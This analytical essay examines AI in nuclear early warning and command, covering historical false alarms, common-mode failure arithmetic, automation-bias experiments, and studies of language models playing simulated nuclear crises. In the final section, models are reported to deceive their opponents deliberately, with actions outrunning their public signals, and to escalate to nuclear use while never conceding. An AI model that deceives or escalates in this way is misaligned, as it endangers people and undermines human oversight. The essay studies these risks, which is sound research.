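The Greenland radar had been operating for only five days when the moon rose in its path. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the popular version, in which the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and notes that some accounts describe panic and others a calm check. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, was still repeating the figure in 2026, quoting an article on AI and deterrence. The official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions neither the percentage nor any panic. Wainstein and his colleagues worked for the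 Pentagon and may have preferred the calmer version, but they also had access to secret records, so their account is probably the better one.

Everyone agrees that the moon was the cause and that engineers soon added a filter. Wright's main point is that no one had thought of the problem during design, and it was discovered only once the system was in use. A machine learning classifier could fail in the same way if its training data contained nothing like the moon.

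In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers when its output somehow reached the regular warning display and caused a false alarm. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The alarm is usually blamed on someone loading the wrong training tape, an explanation that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

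Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter what stopped the alarm. The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time, received warning data directly from some sensors as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers at both noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way while the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing.

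Brown's account weakens the claim that an AI combining all the sensor information would almost certainly have treated the simulation as real. The false data entered the system downstream of the sensors, which were working normally. Software that received only NORAD's processed data would have made that mistake, but software with a direct feed from the sensors could have detected that the two didn't match, as the officers did.

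### The alarms of June 1980

In June 1980 the fault was in a safety check. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the computer began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, reconstructs the night of 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer sent the alert crews to their bombers to start the engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down but stayed on board.

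The false numbers kept coming. At 2:39 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts, and ten minutes later raised it to a more serious level, although by then everyone involved reportedly believed the data were wrong. The higher level triggered further actions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57.

Three days later NORAD put its computers back in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers returned. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft. NORAD formally reported "no" within four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to end its alert.

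Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them to. He asks what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. In 1980 an officer could phone NORAD and learn that the numbers were wrong, but with an AI system the call might not help if nobody at NORAD knew how the software had reached its assessment.

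Brown drew a more comforting lesson from the 1979 alarm, that the system lets people override a computer's mistakes. The events of June 1980 fit both views. Nobody came close to launching a weapon, but it took half an hour to end an alarm that NORAD had called false within three minutes. How much worse an AI assessment would be than the false numbers depends largely on whether officers could still see the sensor data separately. If the assessment replaced the separate displays, they would lose the evidence their predecessors used to catch the error.

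The military kept computers in missile warning after these alarms but changed how they were connected and checked. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the changes. Brown's first remedy after 1979 was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site, so that tests no longer ran on the live system. After 1980 it changed the format of its line checks so that they did not resemble an attack warning. It added software to trace each message through every stage of preparation, and a screen that showed what the other command posts were receiving. Its commander also took charge of releasing all warnings.

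These repairs dealt with known faults. In 1985 GAO reported that false events continued and that the computers at NORAD and other commands still processed data differently.

### Networks and floppy disks

Networks spread within nuclear command much as computers did. In 1972 NORAD began to link the separate warning systems at its headquarters in Colorado. The links gave commanders more complete information, but they also spread errors. In his 1979 memo Brown noted that the system had "properly and automatically" passed the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

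But SACCS, the messaging system of the US nuclear forces, was not connected to the internet. It used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, according to Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. Its core was an IBM computer that had been running in the same place for more than 40 years, according to Oakes, in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, saw its age as an advantage. He told reporters that "you can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address", according to The Washington Times (2019). An IP address is the number that identifies a device on the internet.

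SACCS was therefore a network that stayed separate from the internet. Its designers did not have to decide to exclude the internet, because it did not yet exist. Later officers kept the separation, at first perhaps because such old equipment would have been difficult to connect, and then because they valued the protection. Rossi's remark is slightly overstated, because an isolated computer still takes in data from people and storage devices, and someone could tamper with a disk before it reached the machine.

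In 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks in SACCS with solid-state storage. It did not have to connect SACCS to the internet to do this, so a military can modernise one part of a system while keeping the whole system isolated from outside networks.

That boundary will need more deliberate protection as the rest of the equipment changes. Correll said in August 2026 that the Minuteman III missile was designed to last a decade and has been in service for nearly six (Defense Daily, *Correll Confident In ‘Graceful Transition’ From Minuteman III To Sentinel*). The United States plans to replace it with a new missile, the Sentinel, and is replacing much of its older command equipment as well. Unlike the old machines, which are hard to connect to anything, new ones usually come ready to exchange data. Once the old machines are gone, the separation will last only if the specifications require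 it and someone checks that the builders followed them.

### What made exclusion work

Exclusion worked best when it had a physical boundary. An inspector can examine the barrier around a warhead's exclusion region or check whether a cable joins two computers. NORAD's separate test site gave better protection than Brown's rule about advance warning, because a technician who forgot the rule still could not accidentally load a test into a computer in another building.

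The engineers also had a rule they could test. A strong link either receives the right pattern or does not, and it works without any judgement about why the signal was sent. Donnell wants every safety feature to be "predictable", meaning certain to happen for reasons engineers can identify, analyse, test and control. The melting point of a capacitor meets that standard. Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers kept strong links mechanical for the same reason, long after electronics had become cheap and small.

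Nobody can test the safety of a whole warhead in every possible accident. Drell and colleagues called it physically impossible to confirm safety figures such as one in a million for all contingencies. Engineers can test the parts separately and infer the safety of the whole warhead, but this inference works only if they understand how the parts interact.

Making one organisation responsible helped. Sandia had to make the parts of a warhead work together safely, and a separate safety group, with its own budget and managers, looked for departures from the design principles. By contrast, in 1975 four Air Force offices and eight contractors shared the work of building NORAD's new computer system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had also told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. GAO blamed the division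 of work and the choice of computers for delays of about five years, but not for the false alarms. NORAD took over the last of the contracts in 1979.

It was clear who was responsible for designing safe warheads, but not who was responsible for replacing old ones. The Defense and Energy departments shared that responsibility, and retrofits had to compete with other spending. This may be one reason why half the stockpile in 1990 still lacked a solution that engineers had in 1972.

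Finally, the users had to accept some loss of performance. The armed forces eventually accepted strong links, which cost little and took up little space in a new design. They were less willing to accept a safer chemical explosive. It is much harder to set off in a crash, but has only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. The safer one would have required a slightly weaker warhead, seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, or a range perhaps 10 per cent shorter. The officials judged the safety benefit to be minor because submarines are isolated from the public. Drell and colleagues thought the decision should be reviewed.

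### Whether AI has an equivalent

AI could meet all four conditions in the part of the system between the president's order and the weapon. The equipment is physically distinct, and engineers can inspect it for machine learning software. One military organisation could be responsible for the rule. Excluding AI would reduce performance only slightly, since checking a code and sending a short message do not require it. Strong links and permissive action links would also remain in place whatever software a military used elsewhere. A ban on AI in this part of the system would closely resemble the exclusion region and could be about as strong.

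The information that reaches a president is much harder to protect. A barrier can stop electric current because current differs physically from a proper signal, but no physical property distinguishes an assessment made by AI. It may be a sentence in an ordinary briefing that an officer reads aloud. Cutting every cable between the AI system and the command centre would not keep the assessment out if an analyst had already read the system's summary.

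Another difficulty is deciding what a safe failure would be. An unarmed warhead is safe when it does nothing, so engineers can design every part to fail that way. Weaver suggests that command systems could also use more fail-safe features, as long as they do not block genuine messages. But a warning system has no safe way to fail, because a missed attack and a false alarm can both be disastrous. If submarines could retaliate after an attack, missing the attack would probably be less dangerous than a false alarm, but a commander responsible for bombers on the ground might disagree.

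Engineers also cannot easily multiply probabilities for AI as they do for strong links. Two copies of the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes, and two different models may have learned from much of the same text. If each were wrong once in a thousand times, requiring both to agree would not reduce the risk to one in a million. Engineers would first have to show that the errors were independent, and language models have no property comparable to a melting point from which to work that out.

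A government would also give up more by excluding AI in this case. To keep AI out of every document that might inform a nuclear decision, it would have to keep AI out of much of its intelligence work, where the volume of data makes AI most useful. The Trident decision suggests that officials will resist a safety measure when it takes away something they want and the danger seems remote.

### Recording where information came from

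Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for generative AI offers a way to address the problem of AI-made text in ordinary briefings, especially if procedures also require people to record the source of every other input. The government would then not need to recognise AI-made text by reading it. An officer preparing a warning or an intelligence summary could check the recorded sources and leave out any input the rules did not allow.

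NORAD's repairs after June 1980 are a partial precedent. Tracing software followed each message through its preparation and confirmed that what went out matched what had come in. The commander was responsible for releasing the message. A similar system for AI would give each new assessment a record of the sensors, documents, software and people involved. The record would have to stay attached when people quoted the assessment or combined it with other material.

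The rule could even borrow the idea of a weak link. An item that had lost its record would drop out of the briefing until someone had checked it, just as a melted capacitor disables a warhead. This would be dangerous for warning data, since a missing record could hold back news of a real attack. Such an alert should go through at once, with its source clearly marked as unconfirmed. Leaving an item out of a slower intelligence assessment would usually do little harm.

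However, a briefing is much harder to trace than NORAD's messages. A computer can easily check whether two strings of numbers are identical, but checking whether a summary is faithful to a 40-page report is harder. People also pass on what they have read without remembering where they read it. An analyst who asks a chatbot for background and then writes an assessment in their own words might honestly record no use of AI.

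Even incomplete records would help to reveal common-mode failures. In June 1980, screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon falsely showed attacking missiles because of the same faulty chip in Colorado. If two intelligence reports relied on the same language model, a record of their sources would let the briefer count them as one piece of evidence and look for another that did not depend on that model.

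## How AI can shape a launch decision that a human makes

A promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not specify what that person will know. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that leaders may merely endorse computer outputs they can neither understand nor check. This could happen to a president without anyone planning it, because AI can change an alert at several points between the sensor and the president.

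### One alert, from sensor to president

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a bright heat source in Russia during a large military exercise, and the US military uses AI at every stage between the satellite and the president. No public evidence shows that the US warning system works this way.

AI would first affect which signals the analysts see. Fires and reflected sunlight can look bright in infrared, as missile launches do, so software has to select which signals to show analysts. An analyst can reject a false alert on the screen, but cannot reconsider a real launch that the software has filtered out. People make what researchers call an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice.

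A language model might then summarise the intelligence about the exercise. Suppose the original report states that Russia has moved missile trucks out of their bases, as it does in the same exercise every autumn. A summary that mentions the trucks but leaves out the annual exercise would contain nothing false, but it would make the heat source look much more alarming. An officer would have to read the original report to notice the omission, and the warning teams have only about three minutes.

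Warning teams also give their level of confidence in an alert, such as "medium" or "high". Software could replace these words with a figure such as 99.9 per cent, which sounds more exact. An official might take it for the probability of an attack, when it means only that the software classified 99.9 per cent of its test cases correctly. The probability of an attack could still be about 1 per cent.

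If the alert reaches the president, someone has to present the options, and a program that ranks them needs a measure. If it counts how many US weapons would survive, launching at once scores well, because an attack could destroy missiles still in their silos. If it counts the risk of starting a war by mistake, waiting for the radars scores better. Waiting may not appear on the list at all if the programmers defined an option as a strike plan. Vold, writing in the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce, argues that AI could help commanders by limiting and prioritising their courses of action. A shorter list saves time, but whoever designs the ranking influences a decision that formally belongs to the president. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, predicts more AI involvement in choosing targets and assessing escalation, though perhaps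 not in launch authority.

AI can also change how much time the president seems to have to decide. At a forum in New York in November 2026, Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI processing could shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He added that governments would have to track how complex software behaves while also interpreting other countries' intentions. After a warning of an attack, officials would have to do both in the same few minutes.

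A countdown on a screen can also make a policy look like a fact. Software might show eight minutes left to decide because the first warheads would reach the missile silos soon afterwards. That deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they can be hit. A president who would rely on submarines to retaliate has much longer. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without looking at the forces being commanded. A country without vulnerable silo missiles would have less need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever software produced it.

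The president may also receive assessments from several AI systems. Erskine and Miller point out that the US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, which often treat each other as rivals and will probably build their own AI tools. In a crisis, their assessments could conflict, and the president might have no way to tell which is best. The conflict would at least show the president that the evidence was uncertain. A fault shared by all the systems could be more dangerous, because they might then agree on a wrong assessment.

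### What a second confirmation is worth

The numbers here illustrate the danger of a shared fault. They are hypothetical because governments keep the real error rates secret and no warning system has ever been tested in a nuclear attack.

Suppose that 1 alert in 100,000 is a real attack. A sensor confirms 99.9 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent of harmless events. If p is the share of alerts that are real, d the chance that the sensor confirms a real attack and f the chance that it confirms a harmless event, then after one confirmation

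probability of attack = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With these numbers the result is just under 1 per cent. The sensor is very accurate, but harmless events are so much more common than attacks that its false alarms far outnumber the real attacks. The table makes this clearer by counting cases. It starts with 100 million alerts, which is unrealistically many but keeps the figures whole.

| What has happened | Real attacks | Harmless events | Probability of attack |
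|---|---|---|---|
| An alert, not yet checked | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| One sensor confirms it | 999 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| A second, independent sensor also confirms it | 998 | about 100 | 91% |
| A second sensor confirms it through the same AI system | 998 | about 50,000 | 2% |

The third row shows the value of dual phenomenology, the rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm a warning. An infrared satellite and a radar rarely give the same false alarm, so the second confirmation removes 999 of every 1,000 false alarms that remain.

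In the last row, one AI system interprets the data from both sensors. When it has wrongly confirmed an attack from the satellite data, it makes the same mistake with the radar data half the time, so the second confirmation removes only half of the false alarms. The satellite and the radar still work on different physical principles, but their reports are no longer independent evidence because the AI system can misread both in the same way, a problem called common-mode failure.

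Even a much smaller overlap would make two confirmations far less reliable. If the AI system repeated only one false alarm in ten, two confirmations would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack. If it repeated one in a hundred, the chance would be 50 per cent. Engineers would therefore have to show that shared errors were extremely rare, which they could not do by testing each sensor separately. The officers would have little warning of the problem, because their screens would show two confirmations whether the chance of attack was 91 per cent or 2 per cent.

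A single program that analyzes both satellite and radar data could make the same mistake with both. It might have learned to expect a radar track wherever the satellite reports a launch, and so interpret random noise as a missile. A faulty update could also affect how it handles both kinds of data. Separate programs offer some protection, but less than it seems if their developers adapted them from the same model or trained them on the same simulated attacks.

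The wide spread of AI becomes a problem in itself because it leaves fewer independent checks. When only one office uses a particular model, other offices can check its results by different means, but fewer can do so as more of them adopt it. An analyst who reads the same model's summary before looking at the radar data is also no longer a fully independent check.

The starting probability that an alert is real matters as much as the sensors' accuracy. In a severe crisis, officials might believe that 1 alert in 1,000 is real instead of 1 in 100,000. A single confirmation would then mean a 50 per cent chance of attack, even though the sensor was no more accurate. Officials are right to take a crisis into account, but their view of it may come partly from AI. The summary that left out Russia's yearly routine would raise the starting probability before any sensor data arrived. If the same model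 also helped to interpret that data, its mistakes could enter the calculation twice.

The arithmetic shows that adding a confirmation from the same AI system can make officials far more confident than the evidence justifies. It cannot be used to estimate how likely a false alarm is, because real warning data contain more than a yes or a no. Officers also look at how many missiles are reported, where they came from and where they are going, and each detail can expose an error.

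### Experiments on automation bias

People could limit this damage if they reliably noticed when the software was wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice such errors in military tasks, but not in nuclear warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest study. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the picture hidden. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing, and whether the advice was right.

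Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had misidentified every practice aircraft switched after more than 25 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who had identified every one correctly.

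These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2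 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly finished testing, while the matched public group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But the cadets were no better at accepting good advice, as both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

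This evidence that training helps is encouraging but does not prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in May 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets had also volunteered, and they were already better at the task during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting statistically for practice scores reduces that last problem, but it cannot remove every difference between future army officers and students who answer an online survey.

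Senior officers are closer to the people who would take part in a nuclear conference. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a fictional war against a major power and rated how much they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 when the AI was most precise and 0.59 when it was only moderately precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous.

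These officers did not trust AI blindly, but Lushenko asked what they thought of it and did not test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. The higher trust in shared control could even cause problems in a long chain of command. A general may trust an assessment because an analyst has supposedly checked it, while the analyst assumes that someone more senior will check it again.

None of these studies reproduces the conditions of a nuclear crisis. The time limits in the aircraft task created some pressure, but mistakes had no consequences, and each participant worked alone. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce crisis conditions such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The researchers also wrote the advice that they attributed to an AI, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a current language model, which can explain its reasoning and answer objections.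 A person might find such a model more persuasive, or might catch its mistakes by questioning it.

Two features of the aircraft task probably make automation bias look milder than it would be in a warning centre. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer might see the AI's assessment first and never form a separate view. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system would be right almost every day. An officer who had seen it correctly dismiss thousands of harmless events would have little practice in doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

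Accidents in war show that people under pressure can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame the established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

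### Petrov's decision in 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when the early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer had made an error and did not report an attack to his superiors, as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts. The system had shown only five missiles, and Petrov later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more.

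At the Chicago meeting that Gault covered, Lin argued that nobody can expect a person to know routinely when the machine is wrong. Petrov was right once, and people often cite him as proof that a human in the loop works. But even an officer who recognised nine false alarms out of ten would have only a 35 per cent chance of recognising ten in a row.

To recognise an error, an officer also needs something to compare the machine's output with. Petrov compared the alarm with his own idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war. A modern AI system's assessment might already account for the number of missiles, the political situation and the adversary's doctrine, and could include a plausible explanation for a small attack, such as an attempt to kill the country's leaders. An officer would find it harder to think of an objection that the assessment did not already address.

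With the illustrative numbers above, an alarm from a single kind of sensor has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who dismissed every such alarm would be right 99 times in 100 without any insight, but would also dismiss every real attack. Petrov's correct decision in 1983 is therefore little evidence of how well people can tell real attacks from false alarms. It does suggest that a procedure could sometimes replace an officer's intuition. A rule to wait for confirmation from a different kind of sensor would have led to the same result, provided that the second sensor was independent of the first.

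*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Petrov's action as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and raises the question of whether military AI systems would permit it. The answer depends partly on who receives the warning first. Petrov could stop the alarm because it reached him before it reached the leadership. If an AI system sent its assessment to the duty officer, the military command and the president's staff at the same moment, an officer who disagreed could dispute it only after the others had received it.

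Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can also instruct people to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained officer who follows such a procedure, as American officers followed their checklists in June 1980, would make the same mistake as one with a strong automation bias. A government that wants officers to question AI would have to write down when they may delay a warning, and protect those who delay one in good faith.

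### How AI could expose a false alarm

Supporters of AI in early warning also worry that leaders may believe a false alarm, but they think better software could reduce that danger. *Out of the Loop Again* says that more accurate warning could produce fewer false alarms and could also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise first strike less likely to succeed. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the American promise to keep a human in the loop, told Schneider that it is "profoundly wrong" to reduce that promise to a ban on AI in nuclear command. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection, but would draw the line at the decision to use nuclear weapons.

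The illustrative numbers support this view if the sensors stay independent. Suppose that separate AI programs for the satellite and the radar each cut the rate of wrong confirmations from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. In 100 million alerts, about one harmless event would then pass both checks, down from 100. After two confirmations, the chance of a real attack would be 99.9 per cent. After one, it would be only 9 per cent, so officers would still have good reason to wait for the second.

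A single AI system with the same improved accuracy would be worse than the old pair of independent sensors if it did both checks and half of its mistakes on the first were repeated on the second. About 5,000 harmless events would pass both checks, and an event confirmed twice would have a 17 per cent chance of being an attack. To match the old pair, the system would have to cut its rate of wrong confirmations to one in 500,000, which is 500 times lower than the rate for each original sensor. To show that an AI system makes nuclear warning safer, developers therefore need to show both that it makes fewer mistakes and how often those mistakes coincide.

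AI could also give people more time to decide. Lin suggests using it to resolve conflicting signals faster. In June 1980, a program that traced the false numbers to a single computer might have ended the alarm sooner, and an engineer could have checked its answer fairly easily by inspecting that computer. Lin's conditions for a less risky use of AI include having time to review the result and a known truth to compare it with, and this use meets both. A program used to judge whether Russia's leaders intended to attack would meet neither during a crisis.

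The time AI saves may not go to the president. If analysts finished two minutes earlier, officers could either use those minutes to look for errors or ask for a decision two minutes sooner. Planners might even adopt a faster launch schedule because they knew the software could support it. The same program could therefore compress decisions, as Fausto warns, or allow more time for them, as some hope, depending on the procedures around it.

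People make mistakes without AI, and software does not get tired. Those mistakes are a good reason to look for help, but a weaker reason to replace separate human and technical checks with one system. The crew of the Vincennes and the operators of the Patriot missiles made opposite mistakes, so simply telling people to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias get people to question the output and verify it independently.

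In a warning centre, the satellite and radar teams could each record their own assessment before they saw the AI's. Different developers could build the software for each kind of sensor from different training data, and officers could keep a display of sensor readings that no AI had processed. These precautions would cost money and reduce two of AI's attractions, its speed and its ability to bring everything together in one place. According to Agahi, the tool that the Defense Innovation Unit wants is meant to find connections that human analysts might miss. If every team that was supposed to check the others relied mainly on this tool, a false connection could look like agreement among all of them.

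## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike a missile classifier, which does one job, a language model bought for office work will answer almost any question. An officer who uses one to draft memos could ask it in a crisis how an adversary would react to an ultimatum, without anyone buying or approving new software. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, expects more advice of this kind. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already help shape human strategists' discussions. Nobody can test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers invent crises and record what the models choose.

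### Payne's crisis game

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), each model began every turn by assessing the situation in writing and predicting its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, but the two did not have to match. Payne wanted to learn both what the models did and why.

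Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one sent all forces back to their starting positions. Another 11 covered diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and the top ten ran from nuclear signalling to an all-out attack on cities. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level move by one to three rungs and told only the model that had made the move.

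Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 95 per cent of games. This figure counts every rung from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two that only threaten an attack on cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true share may be somewhat lower. King's College London's own announcement of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same percentage to threats.

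| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both by accident | Once, by choice |
| Action matched signal | 72% of turns | 75% | 50% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this result. Some press coverage misunderstood the rule, under which the program changed the models' moves at random. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes the accidents, which happened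 in 86 per cent of games, as models going beyond what their own reasoning supported.

No model chose one of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times, or on about 7 per cent of moves. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At middle levels, its actions went beyond its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini was unpredictable throughout, and wrote that this reputation was "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Inconsistency could also explain a gap between signal and action, but the models'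 private notes sometimes described the gap as planned. Payne accepts that such notes may not reveal what produced a choice.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Half of these 12 ended well before the deadline because one side had a winning lead. GPT-5.2's play differed most between the two kinds of game. Without a deadline, its highest move in a typical game was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it crossed the line for nuclear use in every game. In one of these games, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes on the 19th. It described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident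 rule turned them into all-out war.

The deadlines came with different stories, however, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of time and scenario. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned of national annihilation and told that "all options must be considered". All three cases of all-out war occurred in these two scenarios. A model that follows such a briefing may be following its instructions more than showing a general tendency to choose nuclear war. This would still be a problem if the model were used as an adviser, since a frightened staff could write a very similar briefing.

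### From the 2024 studies to newer models

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In the second study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

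Later research makes the first finding look less like a fixed property of language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 76 escalation scenarios written by specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

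Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent comes from what the studies count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

An overall chance of 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. So even a model that rarely recommends nuclear use could do so at some point in a long crisis, but this explains only part of the difference.

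Test design explains much of the remaining difference between results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English runs. But it chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When it played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

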